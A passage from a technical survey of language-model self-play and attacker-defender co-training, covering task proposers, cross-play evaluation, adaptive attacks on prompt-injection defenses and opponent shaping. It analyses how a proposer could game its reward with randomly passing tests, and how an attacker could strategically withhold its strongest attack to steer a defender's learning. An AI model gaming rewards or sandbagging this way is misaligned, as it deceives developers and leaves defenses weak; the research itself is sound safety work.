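R-Zero's proposer reward has the same shape as Explorer-Zero's, but $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. No one checks whether that answer is correct, so a badly worded question on which five of ten attempts make the same mistake earns the full reward, and the mistake becomes the solver's training target. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty when many questions in a batch use similar wording. Removing this penalty lowered a four-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

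*Learning What to Practice* (2026) and *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) use the same alternation. The second also rewards questions on which several versions of the solver settle on different answers, so the proposer no longer depends on a single model's uncertainty.

Explorer-Zero alternates between training the proposer and training the solver for four rounds. In the household and science simulations, each round gives the proposer 25 training steps and then the solver 25. With the phone apps, the proposer gets 15 and the solver 50. As in *Dr. Zero*, the alternation is meant to push the proposer towards harder tasks as the solver improves. A proposer step takes about 500 seconds and a solver step about 200, which is a reason to keep the proposer's turn short. Proposer steps are probably slower because the solver has to attempt every new task eight times before the proposer can learn from it.

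Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the proposer helped every model. For Qwen3-8B, however, two thirds of the improvement came without it.

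### Freezing one role in Search Self-play

Lu and colleagues compared three versions of their system on Qwen2.5-7B, training only the solver, only the proposer, or both. The table shows average results over three sets of simple questions and four sets of multi-step ones. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which both roles learned but the program didn't check whether questions were answerable.

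| Training | Simple questions | Multi-step questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| Solver only | 53.3 | 37.4 | 44.2 |
| Proposer only | 57.3 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
| Both | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |
| Both, without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 |

When only the solver learned, its training reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there. The fixed proposer kept writing the same kinds of question, and the solver learned to answer nearly all of them. Some of the remaining failures may be on ambiguous questions, which more training would not fix. A reward this high also gives GRPO less training signal. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, all eight attempts at a question will succeed 43% of the time, and the solver then learns nothing from that question. Accuracy on two of the test sets rose at first and then fell, which suggests that the solver was overfitting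 to the proposer's style.

When the proposer and solver were both trained, the solver's reward rose and later dipped slightly, without a matching drop in its test accuracy. Lu and colleagues take the dip as a sign that the proposer had learned to write harder questions. They conclude that training both is decisively better than freezing either one.

That conclusion is less certain because the two roles share weights. The model trained only as a proposer improved from 44.2% to 52.4% on one set of simple questions without any training in answering them, so writing questions evidently taught it to search. The model trained in both roles had this extra practice as well as harder questions, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Giving the proposer its own weights would separate the two effects.

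Wei and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. They trained one model only to repair bugs, using valid and solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse than the model that both planted and repaired bugs. Those earlier bugs came from a proposer that had already been trained, so the comparison is close to the missing test of a trained and then frozen opponent. But the self-play model had also practised planting bugs, which requires learning how a program works and how to run its tests.

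The last row of the table is easier to interpret. Without the answerability check, training both the proposer and the solver did worse than training the solver alone. Training the proposer helped only when something kept its questions valid.

### Choosing tasks without training the proposer

Training a proposer is a way to get tasks that suit the current solver, and Deng and colleagues argue that there is a cheaper one. Suppose a frozen model writes task $x$ with probability $\pi_0(x)$, and $r(x)$ is the task's difficulty reward for the current solver. A trainer who updates the proposer to raise this reward, with a penalty for drifting from the frozen model, is aiming for the distribution

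$$q(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in their experiments, a task with a reward of 0.89 gains about 800 times as much weight as one with a reward of 0.22. The formula describes which tasks the solver should see, and a developer can try to select such tasks directly.

Their method, Direct Self-Evolving Optimization, works as follows:

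1. A frozen model writes 2,000 tasks.
2. It rewrites each task by changing its structure, for instance by adding a condition or asking for an input instead of an output.
3. The solver answers the new version nine times, and the program calculates its reward from how far the answers agree.
4. If the new version has a higher reward, it replaces the old one. If its reward is lower by an amount $d$, it replaces the old one with probability $e^{-d/\beta}$.
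5. After five passes, the solver trains on the tasks with middling agreement.

A rewrite that lowers the reward from 0.44 to 0.22 has an 11% chance of replacing the original, ignoring a penalty for repetition. Occasionally accepting a worse task keeps the search from getting stuck. For Qwen3-4B, rewriting raised the share of tasks in the useful range from 51% to 69%. The selection only approximates $q$ because it uses noisy rewards and doesn't correct for how likely the model is to write each version.

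Deng and colleagues compared the method with R-Zero and with a control that trained the solver on the frozen model's tasks without rewriting them. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests after three rounds.

| Model | Before training | Frozen, no rewriting | R-Zero | Frozen, with rewriting | Time saved over R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 57% |
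| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 61% |

The frozen generator with rewriting performed best on all three models and took less than half the time. R-Zero's trained proposer improved little, if at all, on the plain control, a much weaker result than Huang and colleagues had reported.

Several details make the method's lead over R-Zero less impressive. For Qwen3-4B, R-Zero was ahead after rounds one and two, and its best score (48.1) was higher than the other method's best (47.7). Some of the tests are also very small. On a separate set of 2,000 competition problems, all three methods finished within a point of one another for every model. The time comparison is also slightly uneven, because the Qwen runs of R-Zero took extra time to write and score questions that their solvers couldn't use in the steps allowed.

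The results therefore support the modest claim that a developer can match R-Zero without training a proposer. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and rewrote the tasks for Qwen3-4B, the average score rose from 47.6 to 49.6. Almost all of that gain came from one test, where it corresponds to four more correct answers out of 30.

### How a proposer can win without teaching anything

Wei and colleagues raise a more basic objection to training the proposer, though their own system does this. They argue that a sufficiently clever proposer can earn its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing useful. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, by contrast, more self-play can keep making both sides stronger.

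The argument starts from the success rate that the proposer should aim for. Under their reward, a bug with a true success rate of $p$ earns on average

$$1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$$

The second term makes the reward higher for harder bugs. The third is the expected loss from a bug that no attempt fixes, which gets a reward of −0.8 instead of the 1 that the rule for solvable bugs would give. The total is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, close to the value of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues read from their curve.

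A proposer that can write the tests could add one that ignores the code and passes at random 26% of the time. This strategy is dominant because it earns the proposer the highest possible average reward whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to give the same result each time doesn't help, because a test can calculate a seemingly random result from the text of the solver's code. If the proposer can't change the tests, it could make the program fail at random and scramble the code so that the solver can't find the cause. That version isn't technically dominant, since the solver could still make the program worse, but the solver has no reason to.

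A proposer with fewer options could use a "tunnel-vision" strategy, in which it picks one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust, such as multiplying long numbers. When the solver improves, the proposer adds digits until the success rate returns to the level that earns the most reward. It could also raise the difficulty by chaining several moderately hard tasks together. Neither a validity check nor a difficulty reward would catch the problem, because each task is valid and has the right difficulty. Rewarding the proposer for the solver's later improvement might discourage this strategy, but it would also give the proposer a direct incentive to steer what the solver learns.

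These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their proposer discovered them. They add that even a very capable proposer might not find them if it didn't understand its own training setup. Their system did fail in a milder way when they told the proposer only to introduce a bug. The proposer made trivial one-line changes, and the solver improved less than it did when the proposer had more detailed instructions.

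Wei and colleagues advise stopping training well before the proposer has fully optimized its reward. The proposer should stay close to the strategy in its instructions while learning to produce valid tasks and roughly judge their difficulty. They also recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real code or documents. Systems that start with almost no outside material, such as R-Zero or Kuba and colleagues' Language Self-Play (2025), can improve a model's reasoning or its ability to follow instructions. But Wei and colleagues think these systems can't teach a model anything beyond the rules of the environment and what it already knows.

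This advice is compatible with useful self-play. Over 150 training steps, their system raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, by 10.4 percentage points, and it did better than training on human-written issues and tests.

### Decline over many rounds

R-Zero's gains don't last indefinitely. Huang and colleagues tracked the average mathematics score of three Qwen3 models over four rounds of 15 solver steps:

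| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The largest model peaked last, and all three finished below their best scores. Huang and colleagues call the decline a collapse, but every model stayed well above its starting score, and the 1.7B model partly recovered. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

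Drift in the proposer may contribute to falling scores, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Deng and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, R-Zero's score fell by 2.2 points in the third round. The score of the control without rewriting fell by 2.1 points, although its proposer was frozen throughout. These declines may be partly due to chance, since neither method's score fell in the third round with Qwen3-8B.

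Both methods also train the solver on its own most common answers, which can reinforce its mistakes. For an idealized version of their method, Deng and colleagues prove that training makes the solver give its majority answer more reliably. They do not prove that training helps the solver find the correct answer when the majority answer is wrong.

Liu, Belli and colleagues provide some evidence that the source of the correct answer matters more than whether the proposer learns. In Explorer-Zero, the proposer first carries out its own task, and the program checks the solver's work against the result. This proves that the task is possible and gives the solver a target that doesn't depend on its own majority vote. In the phone-app simulation, this system kept improving throughout training. In another version, the proposer wrote tasks without trying them, and the solver's majority vote was the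 target. That version improved at first and then lost much of its gain.

They also tested Self-Challenging Agents, in which a frozen proposer writes a task together with a program that checks it. This method did better than their adaptation of R-Zero in all three environments, scoring 66.4% against 24.3% on household tasks. Explorer-Zero did best, at 85.1%, but none of its published ablations froze its proposer, so the benefit of training the proposer is unknown.

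*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the proposer human-written examples. It also trains the solver on tasks of medium difficulty, drawn both from the proposer's output and from human-written tasks that neither model can change.

However, checking answers doesn't keep the tasks varied. As Explorer-Zero's proposer was trained, the share of its phone-app tasks that involved more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, even as the tasks came to need longer chains of dependent steps. Rewarding the proposer for intermediate steps slowed this narrowing, but the effective number of app functions per task still fell by 18%, compared with 26% without the reward.

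## Testing whether co-training has worked

When both models learn, the attacker's success rate during training reveals little about either. A steady rate can mean that both are improving at the same pace, that neither is improving, or that they are cycling through the same strategies.

Researchers who evolve competing robots have long faced the problem of testing whether co-training has worked. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predators and prey for 150,000 generations. With their best method, the final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The predators had become better hunters, but their score against current prey had fallen because the prey had improved too. In five comparison runs, ordinary co-evolution produced no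 lasting progress against older or later opponents.

A defender's training metrics can also be misleading. From round 8 onwards, Tava's defender scored perfectly on its recent training pairs, but most attacks on it still succeeded.

### Cross-play

In cross-play, the developer saves checkpoints of the attacker and the defender at several points in the run, then tests every attacker checkpoint against every defender checkpoint, including earlier and later ones. In the two made-up examples below, each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeed.

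| Progress | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Attacker 2 | 70 | 50 | 25 |
| Attacker 3 | 80 | 70 | 50 |

| Cycling | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Attacker 2 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Attacker 3 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

During training, each attacker faces only the current defender, so the training curve follows the diagonal, which is 50, 50, 50 in both examples.

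Each row holds the attacker fixed, so reading along it shows whether the defender has improved. In the first table, attacker 1 succeeds less often against each later defender. Reading down a column shows whether the attacker has improved, and defender 1 loses more often to each new attacker. In the second table, defender 2 resists attacker 1 well, but defender 3 loses to it 80% of the time, so the defender has lost some of its earlier resistance. If neither side had learned anything, every cell would be about 50.

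The most informative cells are the corners that pair one side's first checkpoint with the other side's last, because only these distinguish progress from cycling. Adjacent checkpoints give similar results in both tables, with each new defender resisting the previous attacker and each new attacker beating the previous defender. A developer who can run only a few tests should start with those corners.

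Average scores can hide which opponents a strategy loses to. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and so ranks above one that beats 498, even if the second wins when the two meet. A defender's failure against one attacker may matter more than its average score.

Each cell also needs enough attacks. With 100 attacks, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Telling 20% from 25% with reasonable confidence takes more than 500 attacks per cell. With ten checkpoints per side, that comes to over 50,000 exchanges, though none involves training.

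### Cross-play in published runs

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues tested each debater against opponents from the same point in training, 5% of training earlier, and 5% later. Against a fixed Bob, the critic, later versions of Alice won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against a fixed Alice, later versions of Bob did better until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles.

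Because these checkpoints were so close together, the early gains alone could have come from either progress or cycling. Alice did improve, since her accuracy against the true answers rose over the same period and also levelled off, at about 40%. Bob has no such outside measure. A fast cycle would have kept producing apparent gains between neighboring checkpoints later in training. Kenton and colleagues saw no such gains, but they could have missed a slow cycle.

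OpenAI's cross-play in *GPT-Red* covers checkpoints that are further apart. In its smaller self-play run, later attackers did better against nearly all defender checkpoints, including the early ones. This is good evidence that the attacker was accumulating skill, whereas in the cycling table the last attacker does badly against the first defender. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily.

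The smallest possible table is two-by-two, with an untrained and a trained model on each side. La Malfa and colleagues include one in their work on attacks split into harmless-looking pieces. Such a table can show that training helped each side, but two checkpoints per side are too few to reveal a cycle.

Cycles occur when language models take part in an arms race. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write and revise programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The model's weights stayed fixed while the programs evolved. The team counted cycles of three programs, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Evolving each new program against up to ten past champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

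That result supports using a pool of past opponents, but the programs also improved without one. When each program faced only the latest champion, later programs still did better on average against 317 human-written programs that none of them had faced before, so a run can contain cycles and still make progress.

Training against a pool also makes cross-play harder to interpret. A defender that has practised against old attackers should do well against them, even if it has learned little that applies to other attackers. Simione and Nolfi recommend testing against opponents from a separate run, which act like a held-out test set.

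### A new attacker against the finished defender

Cross-play only uses attackers from the run itself, and they may all share a blind spot. A more demanding test is to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it:

1. Start the attacker from a model that took no part in the run, preferably from a different family.
2. Train it against the frozen defender until its success rate stops rising.
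3. Train a second copy, with the same budget, against the defender as it was before co-training.
4. Compare the two success rates on requests that neither attacker practised on.

This estimates how far the defender is from its best worst-case score. In the toy game from the discussion of training schedules, a defender that refuses everything looks perfect while the attacker sends only harmful requests. A new attacker would soon learn to send harmless ones, which the defender would wrongly refuse.

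A low success rate is convincing only if the attacker had a fair chance to learn. Against a strong defender, all of a new attacker's early attempts may fail, in which case GRPO provides no training signal. Training the attacker against another model first, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do before co-training, would reduce this problem.

The closest published evidence comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses, using the method they thought most likely to work against each. The methods included reinforcement learning that updated an attacking model's weights, an evolutionary search in which a language model revised attacks, and gradient-based attacks. More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defenses, but the adaptive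 attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the 12 defenses had trained a model on attacks prepared by heuristics or optimization. One of these, Meta SecAlign, let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training gave meaningful protection only if the attacks kept being optimized during training. In principle, that favors training against a learning opponent, but only for the kinds of attack that the opponent can produce. Such training doesn't guarantee protection either, since the attacks also defeated Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a minimax objective, which means it was trained against attacks optimized to get past it.

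None of the 12 was a chatbot co-trained with an attacker model, so these results don't show how well Self-RedTeam or AdvGame would hold up. Later tests of co-trained defenders are more encouraging but less demanding. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that TAP, which searches through branching revisions of an attack, succeeded 10.0% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen defender, about twice the rate of HarmBench's fixed attacks. AdvGame's own attacker reached 11.3% with ten tries per request. The team ran TAP with default settings, but Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluators should tune the attack to the defense.

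Even a thorough automated search can miss weaknesses. On a subset of the defenses, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A defense that withstands one attack may therefore still fail against a better one.

### Attacks from outside the run

Testing a defender against an existing set of attacks takes less compute than training a new attacker. Because these attacks can't adapt to the defender, a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. The DAN prompts, for example, exposed a weakness in Bullwinkel and colleagues' defenders that HarmBench had not.

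The best outside attacks for testing a defender differ from its training attacks in several ways. If only the requests are new, the defender can pass by recognizing a disguise it saw in training. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 therefore also used stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks.

Developers can also test attackers against defenders from outside the run. Bullwinkel and colleagues' strongest attacker trained against GPT-4.1 and succeeded on about 90% of requests against that model. It still succeeded on 82% to 93% against three smaller models it had not trained against. In *Digital Red Queen*, the programs evolved against a single opponent generalized much less well, each beating or tying only 28% of the human-written programs on average.

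### A judge that gave no rewards

Testing a model on new problems doesn't show whether it has learned to exploit its judge. When Kenton and colleagues used a model as the judge, rewards on held-out problems stayed close to rewards on training problems. The gap was much larger when they trained on true answers. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a trick that fools the judge in training will also fool it on new problems, and the held-out reward will rise with the training reward.

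The test therefore needs a different judge from the one used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for rewards and separate classifiers for the final tests. In the AdvGame experiments, one version looked better during training, but a different judge showed that it was worse.

A second judge also makes mistakes. Suppose a defender fails on 1% of attacks, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 2% of safe replies. The measured rate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 99\%$, or about 2.9%, and most of that comes from safe replies flagged by mistake. When success rates are this low, people should read the flagged replies. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

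### Refusals of harmless requests

A defender that refuses everything would pass most of the tests above. Developers therefore also measure how often the trained defender answers harmless requests that look suspicious, and compare that rate with the same model's rate before training.

The scores in that comparison have to come from the same evaluation set-up. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answers 95.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 82.8% for Self-RedTeam and 81.2% for AdvGame. They took the two lower figures from the AdvGame paper, where the untrained model scored 82.4%, but in their own tests the untrained model scored 95.6%. No method changed the rate by more than 1.2 points from its own starting point, so the apparent lead of 13 or 14 points comes from differences in how the teams ran the test.

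Testing on one set of harmless requests may not be enough either. AdvGame's Llama defender answered slightly more of the harmless requests in XSTest after training, up from 84.4% to 88.0%, but its rate on those in WildJailbreak fell by 29 points.

### More than one measure of diversity

Attack diversity needs several measures because attacks can vary in wording, in tactic and in which defenders they beat. For example, Tava's measure and Liu and colleagues' count of tactics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attacker.

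Kumar and colleagues found that, over the rounds of Core War, programs from separate runs became more alike in which human-written opponents they did well against, although their source code stayed as varied as before. They would have missed this convergence if they had compared only the source code.

For language models, a cross-play table gives a similar measure of effect. If two attackers succeed and fail against the same defenders, they may be exploiting the same weakness with differently worded attacks. OpenAI used this idea when it tested whether attacks on one defender also worked on eight others. The measure needs defenders with different weaknesses, because attacks will all look alike if every defender fails in the same way.

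### Matching symptoms to checks

| Symptom | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate stays flat during training | Both sides are improving, neither is, or they are cycling | Cross-play, including the first checkpoints against the last |
| The attacker's success rate falls | The defender has improved, or the attacker has got worse | The newest defender against old attackers, and the newest attacker against old defenders |
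| The defender resists old attackers from its own run but loses to a new one | The run's attackers shared a blind spot, or the new attacker is simply stronger | The same kind of new attacker, trained against the defender from before co-training |
| A new attacker never succeeds | The defender is robust, or the attacker had no early successes to learn from | An attacker trained first against another model, plus human red-teaming |
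| Reward rises, but a second judge sees no improvement | The models are exploiting the first judge, or the second judge is inaccurate | People grade the replies on which the judges disagree |
| Attack success falls on every test | The defender is safer, or it refuses more of everything | Two sets of harmless requests, compared with the untrained model |
| Attacks differ in wording, but one fix stops most of them | The attacker has one tactic in many versions, or the fix is a broad one | Tactic labels, and a comparison of which defenders each attack beats |

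## When a model gains by steering its opponent's learning

An attacker's success rate during co-training can also stay low because the attacker isn't using its best attacks. The defender can learn from each attack that works, so an attacker could collect more reward over a whole run by holding back its strongest attack. This would be opponent shaping, which means acting to change what another learner learns in order to benefit later.

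### Route, incentive and ability

Training can produce opponent shaping only if three conditions hold. One model's output must be able to affect the other's updates. The first model's reward must depend on what the other later becomes. The first model must also be able to find the behavior, either by trial and error or by working it out.

Co-training always gives a model some way to steer its opponent's learning, but how much it can steer varies. A proposer writes every task that the solver practises on. Tava's defender learns refusals only from attacks that succeeded. In a debate, the critic's arguments change the scores that the judge gives the solver.

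An attacker can't steer a frozen opponent's learning, because the trainer doesn't update the opponent's weights. This protection ends when the opponent is unfrozen, and it doesn't cover later models, which the attacker's text may still influence, as when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

Scoring each episode separately removes the attacker's direct incentive to steer the defender's learning. The attacker's text still changes the defender, but an attack earns the same reward whether or not the defender learns from it.

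### An attack worth holding back

Suppose an attacker knows two attacks. The strong one succeeds 90% of the time, but after the defender updates on it once, every attack succeeds only 20% of the time. The weak one succeeds 60% of the time and gives the defender nothing useful to learn. The attacker makes one attack per round for five rounds, and the defender updates after each round.

| Plan | Expected successes | Total |
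|---|---|---|
| Strong attack first | 0.9 + 4 × 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Weak attack throughout | 5 × 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Weak attack four times, then the strong one | 4 × 0.6 + 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Strong attack throughout, frozen defender | 5 × 0.9 | 4.5 |

The attacker gains nothing by delaying its strong attack when the defender is frozen. If the defender is learning, using the strong attack first is the worst plan in the table for the attacker but the best for the developer, who wants to find and fix the weakness.

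Ordinary training favors the strong attack anyway. If half the attacks in the first batch are strong and half are weak, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The strong attack then has an average advantage of +0.35 and the weak one −0.35, so the update makes the strong attack more common. The calculation does not include the later drop to 20%.

The result changes if later rounds count. Let $\gamma$ be the value of a success in the next round relative to one now. With two rounds left, waiting pays if

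$$0.6 + 0.9\,\gamma > 0.9 + 0.2\,\gamma$$

which is true when $\gamma$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. An attacker that valued the next round even half as much as the current one would therefore wait. Scoring each episode separately sets $\gamma$ to zero.

The plan worth 3.3 also works only if the attacker can tell which round is last. An attacker that can't distinguish the rounds has to use the strong attack with the same probability in each, and it does best by never using it, for a total of 3.0. The developer would then end up with a defender that still fails 90% of the time against an attack the attacker could have used from the start.

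### The extra term in LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this kind of reasoning into an update rule, known as LOLA. Let $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ be the learner's expected reward and $V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ the opponent's, where $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are their weights. An ordinary learner moves $\theta^1$ in the direction that raises $V^1$ and treats $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise its reward after the opponent's next update. If the opponent takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, that update is

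$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 V^2$$

where $\nabla_2$ is the gradient with respect to the opponent's weights. For a small step, the learner's reward afterwards is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^\top\, \nabla_2 V^1$$

The added part is the opponent's movement multiplied by its effect on the learner's reward. Foerster and colleagues then differentiate with respect to $\theta^1$ to get the direction of the learner's update:

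$$\nabla_1 V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_2 V^1)^\top\, \nabla_1 \nabla_2 V^2$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, $\nabla_1 \nabla_2 V^2$ measures how a change in the learner's weights would alter the opponent's next step, and $\nabla_2 V^1$ measures how much the learner would gain or lose from that step. Their product, scaled by $\eta$, is the value of steering, so it vanishes when the opponent is frozen ($\eta = 0$).

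The full derivative has one more term, because $\nabla_2 V^1$ also depends on $\theta^1$. That term adjusts the learner to the opponent's expected update without influencing it. Foerster and colleagues omit the term to focus on steering the opponent's learning.

### LOLA in the toy game

In the toy game from the discussion of training schedules, the defender's score is $xy$ and the attacker's is $-xy$, and two ordinary learners spiral away from the equilibrium. The attacker's next step changes $y$ by $-\eta x$, so the defender's score after that step is

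$$x(y - \eta x) = xy - \eta x^2$$

The correction penalizes extreme values of $x$, because a defender that refuses nearly everything pushes the attacker towards sending harmless requests. The full derivative is $y - 2\eta x$, of which LOLA keeps $y - \eta x$. With both the step size and $\eta$ at 0.1, two LOLA players update as follows:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,(y - 0.1x), \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1\,(x + 0.1y)$$

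Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $0.99^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.9901$, so the pair spirals inwards. At $(1, 0)$, where the defender refuses everything and the attacker hasn't yet reacted, an ordinary defender has a gradient of zero and doesn't move, while a LOLA defender has a gradient of −0.1 and starts to move back. If only the defender uses LOLA, the pair circles without spiralling in or out.

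Foerster and colleagues found similar damping in repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Pairs of LOLA players reached the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases, while pairs of ordinary learners never did. But the damping needs small steps. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) proves that two LOLA players in the unbounded toy game move apart forever if the learning rate is above 1. It also points out that the LOLA formula treats the opponent as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both sides use LOLA.

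Damping alone is not evidence of steering. In the toy game, LOLA produces the same updates as extrapolation, the look-ahead rule that Gidel and colleagues analysed. A penalty for drifting from a starting point at the equilibrium also produces these updates. The anticipation term and the steering term are both $-\eta x$, so their effects can't be distinguished in this game.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can gain by steering each other's learning. Each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 0 and its partner −3. Two ordinary learners end up defecting and average −1.98. Two LOLA players, which try to influence each other's learning, average −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat (copying the other's last move). Willi and colleagues tested competitive gradient descent, which anticipates the opponent's step but doesn't try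 to influence it, and found that it led to mutual defection.

### Why ordinary training leaves the term out

GRPO and REINFORCE++ are policy-gradient methods, which estimate how the learner's reward changes with its own weights while the opponent stays fixed. The estimate doesn't account for the opponent's next update, even if the trainer makes it a moment later.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the gradient of the reward that a learner will get after both sides have made several updates. The gradient has three parts: the effect of the learner's current behavior, that behavior's effect on the learner's own later weights, and its effect on the opponent's later weights. Ordinary training estimates only the first part, and only from current rewards.

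Leaving out the effect on the opponent can make a learner worse by its own long-run measure. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this in the unbounded toy game with a learning rate of 0.75. The defender chooses a starting $x$, both players take one gradient step, and only the score after that step counts. If the attacker starts at $y = 1$, the score is

$$(x + 0.75)(1 - 0.75x)$$

This is 0.75 at $x = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.81 at $x = 0.29$. A defender that accounts for its own next step but ignores its influence on the attacker keeps raising $x$ until $x$ reaches 1.33. The attacker's step then takes $y$ to exactly 0, and the defender scores 0.

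Adding later rewards to each episode's score would not be enough to restore the incentive under GRPO. All the attempts at one request in a batch contribute to the same defender update, so they lead to the same later defender. Any later success would add the same amount to every attempt's score, and subtracting the group's average would cancel it. A trainer can detect a benefit from holding back only by comparing attackers whose defenders learned separately.

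### One long episode of many updates

Such a comparison is the basis of M-FOS, which Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, tested on small games. M-FOS treats the opponent's learning as part of the game:

1. The program creates a new opponent with random starting behavior.
2. A neural network looks at both players' latest strategies and chooses M-FOS's strategy for the next round.
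3. The players score the round, and the opponent makes its usual update.
4. After 100 rounds, the program adds up M-FOS's rewards and uses the total to train the network.
5. The process starts again with new opponents.

The 100 opponent updates form one long episode, so M-FOS can give up reward in round 5 and recover it in round 50. It doesn't need to be given the opponent's learning rule, since it learns from experience how opponents change. The table shows average rewards per round against an ordinary learner, with the opponent's reward second.

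| Player | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary learner | −1.98 / −1.98 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| LOLA | −1.30 / −1.52 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 / −2.14 | 0.20 / −0.20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the opponent has learned to cooperate. It then alternates between defecting and a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the opponent but keeps most of the benefit for M-FOS. The opponent ends up with a score below −2, the score it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

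The result in matching pennies matters more for red-teaming, where the two sides' interests are mostly opposed. M-FOS gains in that game because the opponent learns predictably and can be drawn repeatedly into strategies that M-FOS can exploit. None of the gain comes from getting the opponent to cooperate. Part of it may come from speed, since M-FOS can replace its whole strategy each round while the ordinary learner takes one gradient step. Lu and colleagues tested a faster opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, which was given M-FOS's next strategy and played a best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation.

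Two M-FOS players trained together scored 0 in matching pennies and −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the advantage disappeared when each could steer the other's learning.

Applying this method directly to co-trained language models would take an enormous amount of compute. In these games, a handful of numbers describes a whole strategy, and M-FOS trained on batches of 4,096. With language models, one long episode would be an entire co-training run, and a single AdvGame run took up to 48 hours on 16 processors. The method takes much less compute if the opponent learns in context, meaning from the text in front of it and without any change to its weights. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that sequence models trained against varied partners come to shape each other's in-context learning.

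### Selection can bring the incentive back

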